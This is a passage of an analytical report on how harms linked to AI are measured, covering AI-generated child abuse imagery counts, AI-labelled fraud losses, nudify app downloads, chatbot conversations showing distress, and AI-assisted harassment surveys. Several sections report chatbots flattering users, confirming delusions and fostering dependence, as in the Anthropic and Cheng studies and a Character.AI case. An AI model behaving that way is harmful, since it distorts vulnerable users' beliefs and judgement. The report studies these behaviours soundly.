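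The next annual total may be no easier to interpret. NCMEC noticed "significant reporting improvements" from Amazon in early 2026. If Amazon now sends only matches that it has confirmed, the AI total could fall by more than half without any change in abuse. Reporting changes can also raise totals. Companies' reports of child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, which NCMEC attributes to the REPORT Act, a 2024 law that made such reports mandatory.

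### From 13 videos to 3,443

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has its own analysts assess each image, so its figures avoid the checkbox problem. Its analysts found 3,440 photo-realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024 (IWF, *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels*, 2026). Almost two-thirds fell into the most severe legal category. The IWF later revised the total to 3,443. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026), which compares harm from deepfakes with research effort, uses this 260-fold rise as one of its measures of harm.

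AI video improved a great deal in that time, so a large real increase is likely. But the multiple means little, because the baseline is only 13 videos. If the analysts had missed 87 videos in 2024 and none in 2025, the true increase would have been 34-fold.

The videos also come in clusters. The Japan Times reported that in the first half of 2025 the IWF found 1,286 of them on 210 webpages with AI-generated material, an average of about six per page. Some pages may have held far more, so an analyst who came across one large collection could noticeably change the annual total.

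The number of still images fell, however. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) counts 8,029 AI images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before, which implies about 7,040 in 2024. Subtracting the videos from each total leaves about 7,030 stills in 2024 and 4,590 in 2025, a fall of about 35%.

The IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the 2025 figure in this comparison as 4,512. At this pace, the 2026 total would be 2.8 times the 2025 total, but only 1.8 times the 2024 total.

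Offenders may have switched from stills to video in 2025, or analysts may have spent more of their time on video. Analysts may also have stopped recognising some of the AI-generated stills. They used to spot them by an overly polished look, but this no longer worked in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Better image generators can therefore lower the count, because analysts file more fakes as photographs, but can also raise it, because more of the output is realistic enough to qualify. Figures for the pages analysts checked and the hours they spent each year would help to separate a change in the material from a change in the search. AI-generated images are still a comparatively small part of the CSAM that analysts deal with (IWF, 2026).

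### Children who ask for help

Report Remove, a service the IWF runs with the helpline Childline, comes closer to counting victims. Under-18s in the UK use it to report sexual images of themselves, and the IWF tries to have the illegal ones removed or blocked. In 2025 it received 397 reports in which the child believed at least some of the imagery was fake. It received 420 in the first half of 2026, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). The number of these reports that analysts confirmed as illegal rose from 221 to 268.

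Analysts confirm that an image is illegal, but they rely on the child to say whether it is fake. Children have been able to mark an image as fake only since 2025, and the option covers ordinary photo editing as well as AI.

More children are also using Report Remove for images of all kinds. It received 1,894 reports in 2025, 66% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026). About 21% of them involved suspected fakes. If the service received 2,000 reports in the first half of 2026, that share has not changed. That total is plausible, because reports of sexual extortion also passed their 2025 total within six months. The figures therefore suggest that more children are seeking help over fakes, but not necessarily that fakes have become more common relative to other images.

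Both numbers are far lower than surveys of victims suggest. The UK has nearly 5 million people aged 12 to 17. If classmates or strangers made sexual deepfakes of 1 in 1,000 of them in a year, there would be about 5,000 victims, 12 times the number of reports in 2025. UNICEF's surveys found rates of up to 1 in 25 in other countries.

Counts of requests to take images down have similar limits. NCMEC's free Take It Down service creates a digital fingerprint of each file so that participating platforms can find and remove copies. In 2025, it received more than 130,000 submissions concerning 273,000 images and videos. The published total combines real images with AI-generated ones, and includes both images that had already appeared online and images that people feared would.

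The service is separate from the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which since May 2026 has required platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Counting requests under the Act would not give the number of victims, because one fake posted on ten sites can lead to ten requests. Platforms would also have to report AI-made images separately to show how much of the problem is due to AI.

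Takedown records are better for measuring how long an image stays up, which is part of the burden on the victim. NCMEC sent platforms more than 172,000 notices about images of children in 2025, and removal took 2.6 days on average, or about 62 hours. That is longer than the Act now allows, although this time is counted from when NCMEC contacted the platform, not from when the image appeared.

### What makes a fraud complaint "AI-related"

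The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers just over a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The FBI labelled 22,364 of them AI-related, with reported losses of $893 million. These complaints made up 2.2% of the total and 4.3% of all reported losses.

| AI-related losses in 2025 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $632 million | 71% |
| Business email compromise (such as fake payment orders from a boss) | $30 million | 3% |
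| Romance and other confidence scams | $19 million | 2% |
| Of which "distress" scams | Just over $5 million | 0.6% |
| Everything else | $212 million | 24% |

In distress scams, a caller imitates a relative in trouble, sometimes with a cloned voice. These scams get a lot of attention but accounted for less than 1% of the losses. Most of the money went to investment scams, in which AI may write the messages or produce a video of a celebrity endorsing the scheme.

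A complaint gets the label if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Someone's report of losing their savings to a fake "AI trading bot" could qualify even if the scammers used no AI. A father's report that he paid a ransom after hearing his daughter's cloned voice would not qualify if he still thought the recording was real. The FBI's breakdown by crime type covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints, so there is little evidence of what role AI played in the rest.

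The FBI points out that investment scams of all kinds cost more than $8 billion, and takes this as evidence that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That may well be true, but there would be the same gap between total losses and those reported as involving AI if most scammers didn't use AI.

Both kinds of labelling error could be large. If half of the $632 million came from scams that only mentioned AI, the total would fall from $893 million to $577 million. The FBI also recorded about $20 billion in losses without the label. If AI played a part in 5% of those, the total would more than double, to $1.9 billion. Even if every loss were labelled correctly, we still wouldn't know how much of the total AI caused.

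The FBI's reports do not yet give a trend in AI-related complaints. Their comparison of complaints from people over 60 lists the AI label as "not captured" in 2023 and 2024, although Raza reports that complaints flagged for synthetic media have grown more than tenfold over the years the reports cover.

### Correcting for victims who never complain

Many fraud victims never contact the FBI, so reported losses are too low. The Consumer Federation of America tried to correct for this by estimating that online crime cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, about seven times the reported figure, and that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The article describes the $6.3 billion as an addition to other losses. However, the FBI labels crimes as AI-related in addition to recording their type, so the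 $893 million in losses with that label is already part of its overall total.

The correction is a single division:

*estimated losses = reported losses ÷ share of losses that victims report*

The estimate of $6.3 billion implies that victims reported about 14% of their losses. Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Assumed share of losses reported | Estimated AI-related losses |
|---|---|
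| 50% | $1.8 billion |
| 25% | $3.6 billion |
| 14.2% | $6.3 billion |
| 10% | $8.9 billion |
| 5% | $17.9 billion |
| 2% | $44.7 billion |

The lower the share, the more a small error in it changes the estimate. Lowering the share from 50% to 25% adds $1.8 billion, but lowering it from 5% to 2% adds nearly $27 billion.

Surveys can measure the share of victims who complain, but the formula needs the share of lost money that complaints cover. The two are easy to confuse, but they probably differ because people who lose more probably complain more often. This invented example has two groups of victims.

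| | Large losses | Small losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 1,000 | 100,000 | 101,000 |
| Loss per victim | $100,000 | $500 | |
| True losses | $100 million | $50 million | $150 million |
| Share of victims who complain | 30% | 3% | 3.3% |
| Reported losses | $30 million | $1.5 million | $31.5 million |

Dividing the reported $31.5 million by the 3.3% of victims who complained gives about $960 million, more than six times the true loss. Correcting each group separately gives the right answer. Overestimating losses in this way is a serious risk with AI-related fraud, because reported losses are concentrated in a small number of expensive cases. The average AI-related investment complaint involved about $145,000.

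The complaint rate for fraud in general isn't quite the right rate to use, because a loss enters the AI total only if the victim both complains and mentions AI. If victims report 14.2% of their losses, and mention AI in half of the complaints where scammers used it, the estimate doubles from $6.3 billion to $12.6 billion. This assumes that every complaint already labeled as involving AI did involve it.

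### 5.5 billion downloads of what?

Another approach is to count the tools. For *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), the US watchdog Tech Transparency Project tested in October 2026 how easily a teenager could get nudify apps. Researchers set up two Apple accounts and two Google accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, and turned on parental controls for one of each. They searched the app stores for 14 terms and tested the first 15 apps that each search returned, using AI-generated photographs of women who don't exist.

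They found 135 nudify apps that the accounts could download. According to the analytics firm AppMagic, people had downloaded these apps 5.5 billion times, and the apps had earned $3.9 billion.

This is a convincing test of access. Every account could download dozens of the apps, with or without parental controls, and Apple and Google both showed the accounts advertisements for such apps. After the researchers contacted the companies, Apple tightened its rules and Google suspended apps that broke its policies. Apps that the companies removed from the stores still worked on the test phones.

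The download total is a much weaker guide to harm. It amounts to two downloads for every three people on Earth, and most were probably not for making fake nudes. The search terms included "AI photo editor", "face swap" and "AI video generator", and the researchers classed apps by what they could do, not by what people mainly used them for. A popular photo editor would therefore qualify if it could undress someone in a picture, and all of its downloads would count, including those by people who only wanted to edit ordinary photos. The apps averaged about 41 million downloads each, so a few very popular general-purpose editors could account for much of the total.

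Apple complained of developers who add nudify features after it has approved an app. The download total would still include people who installed such an app before it could undress anyone. One person can also download an app several times, on different phones. But the total can also understate the harm, because it leaves out nudify websites and one download can lead to hundreds of images.

If 1 download in 100 led to a single fake nude of a real person, the apps would have produced 55 million such images, but at 1 in 10,000 they would have produced 550,000. The download figures give no basis for choosing between these rates. The developers could estimate the actual rate by sampling the edits that users request, as X could with Grok. Revenue isn't a reliable guide to the rate either, because a subscription may also pay for ordinary editing tools.

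## How often do private conversations with chatbots do harm?

Chatbot companies keep records of users' conversations. Outsiders see only the conversations that users share or that emerge in lawsuits, and those are usually the worst or the strangest. Only the provider can draw the random sample needed to estimate how often harm occurs.

The provider first defines a category, such as signs of suicidal intent. Software then classifies a sample of conversations, people check some of its labels, and the provider reports the flagged share of users, messages or conversations. This method can't reveal harms the provider isn't looking for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first looked for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress.

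### 1.2 million people a week

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the share of ChatGPT users showing each of three kinds of distress or dependence. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted these shares into numbers of people, based on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

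| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |

The user figure for suicide covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. One person can appear in several rows, so the number of people showing any of these signs could be anywhere from 1.2 million to 3 million.

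A weekly figure doesn't show how many people are affected in a year. If the same 1.2 million people showed suicidal signs every week, the annual number would also be 1.2 million. If they were different people each week, it would be about 62 million.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these figures a lot. False positives are a particular risk, as in surveys of rare harms. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged 1 user in 1,000, 800,000 of the 1.2 million cases would be false. The announcement doesn't give the software's false positive rate or sensitivity. The software may also miss cases. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content because a classifier underestimated its severity, though this may not be the classifier behind the estimates.

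### How many received a bad reply?

The 1.2 million people appear to be in distress, but most may have been in distress before they opened ChatGPT. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, according to the government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will therefore have many suicidal users, even if it never makes anyone worse. The 0.15% measures what this report calls exposure. ChatGPT may also have helped some of these users, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that a full analysis should subtract the harm that AI prevents.

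Estimating harm from exposure requires knowing how often ChatGPT replied badly in real conversations. OpenAI published only results from deliberately difficult tests and how much the rate of bad replies in real conversations fell after it updated its GPT-5 model.

| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired replies, real use | Fall in tests graded by software | Fall in tests graded by clinicians |
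|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 94% | 42% |

The clinicians' lower figures don't prove that the software was too generous, because the third column compares the update with an older model, GPT-4o, while the first two compare it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The clinicians also agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of replies, when tossing coins would produce 50% agreement.

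The amount of harm left after a 65% fall depends on how common bad replies were before the update. If 10% of the 1.2 million suicidal users had been getting a bad reply each week, 42,000 still would, compared with 4,200 if it had been 1%. The test scores don't show which is closer, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and says the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Mengesha and colleagues still had to rely on the scores when they extended OpenAI's figures to all US chatbot users.

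The rate per reply can also understate the risk to a person. If 1% of replies were bad and someone in crisis received 50 replies, the chance of at least one bad reply would be about 40%, assuming the errors were independent. A conversation can also do harm even if no single reply breaks the rules. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* describes a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months in a relationship with a Character.AI persona. Checking each reply separately could miss such a case, because the harm may come from the relationship as a whole.

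### Conversations that weaken a user's judgement

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has studied a wider and less obvious set of harms. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what the user did next.

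The study covered 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small AI model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a larger model graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Potential harm | What counts as severe | Severe | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | About 0.5% |
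| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | 0.01% to 0.076% | About 0.5% |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions across different areas of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | About 0.9% |

(The last column divides the number of conversations in the study's detailed analysis of each type by 1.5 million.)

Distorted beliefs are the most common severe problem, at about 1 conversation in 1,300, but distorted actions are the most common when moderate cases are also counted. If a company published figures for only one of these thresholds, its choice would affect which problem looked like the main one.

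Claude endorsed users' existing beliefs more often than it invented falsehoods. In one group of conversations, it told users they were right that they were under surveillance and treated technical glitches as evidence. In another, it wrote complete romantic messages for users to send and told them how long to wait before sending them.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found that users had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, about 720 in the sample. In another 0.018%, about 270, users had taken actions that didn't fit their values. Some sent a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most of those with distorted beliefs still held them and expressed no regret, and people who regret something later may never tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues therefore think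 the true rates are probably higher, although mislabelled conversations could have inflated these estimates.

The published accuracy checks do not rule out mistakes in how the software graded severity. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but this measure counts a "severe" grade as close enough when the human chose "moderate". The software graded about 6,000 cases of distorted beliefs as moderate and 1,100 as severe. If it had wrongly raised 600 conversations from moderate to severe, more than half of the severe cases would be errors. The initial screening also missed a little over 10% of the relevant conversations, which would make the counts too low.

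The overall rates also depend on what people use Claude for. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of the total. A chatbot that people use mainly for companionship could have a much higher overall rate even if it handled each topic as Claude does.

To find out how users felt about these conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. User ratings are therefore a poor way to detect this harm, and a company that trained its models to maximise them could make it worse. The share of rated conversations with such potential also rose over the period, especially after May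 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

Comparing these figures with OpenAI's can't show which chatbot is safer, because OpenAI counted users in a week, Anthropic counted conversations, and the two companies looked for different things.

### What happens after the conversation

A transcript can't show whether someone became lonelier over the following month, or whether that would have happened without the chatbot. Experiments can come closer to answering these questions.

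OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the largest trials, which Fang and colleagues reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups for four weeks. Each group used one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) for one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less.

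This doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to spend, and lonely people may spend longer. The study also had no group without a chatbot. The randomised conditions had mixed effects. For example, personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence compared with open-ended ones.

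With about 109 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it was fairly large, around 0.4 standard deviations. The trial was also far too small to study crises, because at OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, only one or two of the 981 participants would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week.

According to the MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. The study had given OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of encouraging users to take a break during very long sessions, but the company didn't act on the idea for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected.

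OpenAI now uses such reminders. In October 2026 it said that teenagers paused or left within five minutes in nearly half of their conversations where one appeared, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. The company presented this as a sign that its measures were working, but many long conversations would have ended in those five minutes anyway. OpenAI could find out how many by withholding the reminder from a random selection of long conversations.

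The evidence on flattery is stronger, because researchers can randomise which replies people receive. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with about 2,400 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again, which fits the ratings in Anthropic's data.

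Random assignment makes it reasonable to say that flattery caused these differences, but Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they intended to do. The experiments don't show how many friendships ended as a result, or whether the effect grows or fades over months of use.

### Which companies have published figures?

OpenAI has disclosed more since 2025, but little of it measures harm. It reported in October 2026 that teenagers use ChatGPT for an average of under 15 minutes a day and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Both figures measure exposure, and the average barely reflects the heaviest users. If 2% of teenagers spent three hours a day on ChatGPT, they would add less than four minutes to the average.

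OpenAI has also released test scores for its GPT-Live voice models. On prompts chosen to be difficult, the main model did better than its predecessor on self-harm (0.96 versus 0.89) but worse on emotional reliance (0.82 versus 0.88). Such scores can show that a new model has become worse in one respect, but not how many people are harmed.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, Google had not published the share of Gemini users who have suicidal conversations as of May 2026. They also use no separate rate from Meta or Character.AI, and their estimate relies on ChatGPT's rate for every platform. This is a particular weakness for Character.AI, which had about 45 million monthly users in 2025. Character platforms are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with users instead of challenging them, so ChatGPT's rate may be far too low for these platforms.

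### Who should check the companies' work?

OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to count, where to set the thresholds and which results to release. Their own models also did much of the grading. OpenAI's technical notes on its October 2025 update explain that language models judged whether test replies broke its policies. If a policy omits a kind of harm, a reply that causes it can still pass. OpenAI also says that its methods will change and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones, so a narrower definition could lower the figures and be mistaken for an improvement in safety.

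Companies have reasons to want low figures. Several US states sent OpenAI a subpoena over user safety as it prepared to sell shares to the public, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Still, neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's figures look like an attempt to hide the problem. OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million made headlines, and Anthropic reported that users liked the conversations it was worried about.

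There is a good case for keeping the transcripts closed. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, affairs and suicidal thoughts, and the details can identify someone even without a name. People in distress might also stop confiding in a chatbot if they thought researchers would read what they wrote. Some company staff already read these conversations. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team unable to keep up, and reports that one person who did this work felt she read people's diaries for a living. Sharma and colleagues limited this intrusion by having software summarise groups of similar conversations, and viewed no user's data without permission.

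Privacy is a reason not to publish transcripts, but an outside auditor doesn't need published transcripts to check a company's figures. If companies published the transparency reports that Narayanan and Kapoor proposed, the auditor could test the figures in several ways.

- **Inspect a sample on the company's premises.** Auditors bound by confidentiality could read 400 randomly chosen flagged conversations and estimate the share of correct flags to within about five percentage points. They would also need a sample of unflagged ones, as with Grok's images. This gives the most direct check, but strangers would read private conversations.
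- **Test the classifier on invented conversations.** If auditors wrote 500 conversations with signs of suicidal intent and the software caught 400, its sensitivity would be about 80%, give or take 3.5 points. No user loses any privacy, but real conversations may be harder to classify.
- **Apply the same definitions everywhere.** Anthropic has published the instructions it gave its classifier. Other companies could run them on their own conversations, which would make the results easier to compare.
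- **Study conversations that users donate.** In *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, Steven Adler examines the chat log of a man whom ChatGPT had drawn into a delusion, and urges OpenAI to use safety classifiers to find users at risk. Donated logs can reveal failures in detail, but people with bad experiences are more likely to share them, so they can't provide a rate.

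Outsiders can also test a product with their own accounts, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did for its October 2026 *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert.

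OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, and that most of the tests had probably finished by then. According to 凤凰网, Common Sense Media said some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI's logs would show when each account became active and whether the company's software had flagged the conversations. An auditor could use them to resolve the dispute without reading any real teenager's messages.

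## How can AI-assisted harassment be told apart from the rest?

Online harassment was common before generative AI. In a survey of 1,316 American teenagers in April and May 2022, nearly half said someone had bullied or harassed them online, according to Pew Research Center's *Teens and Cyberbullying 2022* (2022). ChatGPT came out that November. If the same survey found the same share today, AI might have made no difference, replaced older methods, or made life much worse for the teenagers who were already targets. If the share had risen, the cause might be something other than AI.

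AI could add to harassment in at least four ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| What AI may add | Example | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of abuse | A realistic fake nude of a classmate | Victims report a type of abuse that used to be rare, with no matching fall in other types |
| Greater volume | One person sends hundreds of differently worded insults | The number of abusive messages per harasser rises once harassers have the tool |
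| Lower effort or skill | A pupil who can't edit photographs makes a fake in a minute | The number of harassers rises, and the new ones say they would not have done it by hand |
| Better targeting | A threat mentions the victim's street and her child's school | More threats contain accurate personal details |

The categories overlap. Matlach, Oehmig and von Bredow (2026), in *Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) Abuse*, describe people using "nudification" tools to remove hijabs from pictures of Muslim women. A skilled photo editor could have done this 20 years ago, so AI may have reduced the skill required rather than created a new kind of abuse. They also argue that AI has lowered the barriers to image-based abuse more broadly. That is very plausible, but showing that more people commit abuse as a result would require counting the perpetrators. The makers of nudify apps are certainly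 looking for new customers. Meta removed more than 344,000 advertisements for such apps from Facebook and Instagram between November 2025 and January 2026, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

### Five views in 10,000, or one teenager in eight

Working out AI's share of harassment requires a total, which depends heavily on who counts it. Instagram produced two very different measurements in the summer of 2021.

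| | Platform metric | User survey |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July to September 2021 | 27 June to 8 July 2021, with questions about the previous seven days |
| Unit | Views of content | People |
| What counts | Bullying and harassment that breaks Meta's rules | Whatever the user considers bullying or an unwanted sexual advance |
| Result | 0.05% to 0.06% of views | Among users aged 13 to 15, 13% received unwanted sexual advances and roughly 12% were targets of bullying |

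The platform metric comes from *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* (Rosen, 2021). The survey, which staff called BEEF (for "Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework"), covered about 238,000 users, according to The Record. Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned as a consultant on Instagram's well-being team, made the survey results public in 2023.

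The survey's most alarming figures were too high. In October 2021 Bejar emailed Mark Zuckerberg that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted advances in the past week and 21.8% had been targets of bullying. Bejar (2023) later explained in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* that these were shares of the teenagers who had reported at least one bad experience, not of all teenagers. Slides from Instagram (2024), which became a court exhibit, show that 54.1% of the age group had reported one. Multiplying 24.4% by 54.1% gives 13%, the figure that Bejar (2023) gave the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*. The same correction lowers the bullying figure to roughly 12%, which fits the slides' figures of 14.4% for boys and 8.6% for girls.

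Bejar's figure that 51% of all users had a "bad or harmful experience" each week also needs careful interpretation. The survey asked each person about five issues chosen at random from a list of 22, which included seeing too many advertisements and having the app crash.

Most of the gap that remains after these corrections could come from the units, because the survey counts people and the metric counts views. Suppose 10,000 teenagers each view 2,000 items a week, making 20 million views. If 0.055% of those views are of bullying, that is 11,000 views. If 1,200 of the teenagers (12%) were each the target of one abusive comment, and about nine people saw each comment, the total would be almost the same, at about 10,800 views.

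Private messages widen the gap because they add almost nothing to a count of views. In the survey, 68.6% of people who had received unwanted advances said it happened in a direct message or chat.

The metric also leaves out much of what users find hurtful. According to Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021), it covers only bullying that reviewers can identify without further information, such as a report from the target. When Bejar's 16-year-old daughter posted about cars, someone commented "Get back to the kitchen". She found the comment deeply upsetting, but it was far from breaking the rules. In Bejar's earlier work at Facebook, half of the experiences that teenagers rated as most intense involved content that looked harmless to outsiders.

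The survey probably counts some trivial cases, because its question on bullying included being "insulted or disrespected" and being left out. People also misremember dates, which is why Meta's researchers offered "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" as a separate answer.

Meta disputed that the two measures conflict. In *His job was to make Instagram safe* (2023), a Wall Street Journal article, company spokesman Andy Stone said that Meta valued and acted on both. He added that the survey covered users worldwide and did not define unwanted advances precisely. The lack of a precise definition is a weakness, but the worldwide sample doesn't make the 13% less troubling. Stone also pointed to research indicating that teenagers face similar harassment offline, which bears on whether Instagram causes the harm but not on how often it happens on Instagram.

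The dispute reached a federal court in Oakland in August 2026, when four US states took Meta to trial. Bejar testified that internal studies had found much higher rates of harmful experiences than Meta acknowledged publicly, according to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*. *What's in Meta's teen social media settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta settled in the second week for up to $17.1 billion while denying the allegations.

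Neither measure identifies AI-assisted abuse. The survey is still a useful baseline because it predates ChatGPT by more than a year. If Meta asked the same questions again, the answers would show how much the total amount of abuse has changed since then.

### Can victims tell that AI was involved?

Some surveys ask about AI directly. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025) surveyed women activists, journalists and other public communicators for UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, between August and November 2025. Of the 558 who answered a question about AI, 23.8% said they had experienced online abuse that involved AI. The rate was 30% for writers and other public communicators, 28% for human rights defenders and activists, and 19% for journalists and media workers.

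The 558 include women who had reported no online abuse. About 448 of the 641 women in the survey had reported some. If all 448 answered the AI question, about 30% of them believed that AI had played a part. These rates don't apply to women in public life generally, because Posetti and colleagues recruited through professional networks and say that their results are not generalisable. The women also came from 119 countries, an average of only about five per country.

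The question began "To the best of your knowledge", and the published results show only the answers "yes", "no" and "prefer not to say". None of these fits well for a woman who didn't know whether AI was involved.

A victim's ability to tell whether AI was used depends on the kind of abuse. She can recognise a nude image as fake because she never posed for it, though she may not know whether AI made it. Text gives her much less evidence. Five hundred hostile messages could come from one person with a chatbot or from 500 people without one, and a stranger who knows her address could have found it with an ordinary search engine. Victims' answers are therefore most useful for detecting new kinds of abuse, particularly fake images and cloned voices, but they are poor evidence of how AI affects the volume of abuse, the effort it takes or how it is targeted. Publicity about AI may also lead some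 women to suspect it where nobody used it.

News coverage can blur the distinction further. A second report from the same survey, published in April 2026, found that 12% of the women had had personal images shared without consent, according to UN Women's *Reports to police of online violence against women journalists double since 2020* (2026), and that 27% had received unsolicited sexual advances or similar messages, according to Euronews' *Virtual rape, AI and deepfakes are silencing women in public life* (2026). The Euronews headline mentions AI, but neither kind of abuse requires it.

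Asking other people about the victims isn't necessarily better. In *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared*, Banerji (November 2026) reported EdWeek Research Center survey data showing that many American educators don't know much about the risk of deepfakes. A teacher can report a fake image of a pupil only after hearing about it and realising that it is fake. Lessons about deepfakes could therefore raise the number of cases that teachers report even if pupils' behaviour doesn't change.

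### Repeating the same questions

Researchers can ask about harassment of all kinds, in the same words, before and after AI tools spread, so that victims don't have to tell whether AI was used. Posetti and colleagues did this with women journalists and media workers, repeating a question from a 2020 survey. The share who had experienced online violence in their work was 73% in 2020 and 75% in 2025, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

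This is some evidence against a large rise in the share of women journalists who face abuse, but it doesn't measure the volume of abuse. A woman who received ten abusive messages in 2020 and a thousand in 2025 would answer "yes" both times. The share who linked offline attacks or harassment to online violence rose from 20% to 42%. AI may have contributed, but so may growing political hostility to journalists, and different women answered each time.

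Bejar wants regulators to make platforms run such surveys of teenagers and publish the results every quarter. Fixed questions would help because the platforms' own metrics keep changing. On Facebook, bullying and harassment fell from 0.14–0.15% of views in the third quarter of 2021 to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, even as generative AI spread, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). The figure rose later that year, largely because Meta had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). In March 2026 Meta said it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. It could keep the series comparable by labelling the same sample with both the old and new methods and publishing both results.

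### Comparing places with and without a tool

Another approach is to look for a jump in harassment when a tool appears, or a drop when someone restricts it. The main risk is that something else changes at the same time. For example, the Center for Countering Digital Hate compared comments aimed at US lawmakers before and after Meta cut back its moderation in 2025. Threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports Meta's reply that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025. Both claims could be true, since comments to lawmakers are a tiny part of what people see on Meta's platforms. A researcher using the same comments to study AI could easily have blamed chatbots for the effect of the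 moderation change.

A comparison group helps. In this invented example, one country blocks nudify apps and a similar country doesn't.

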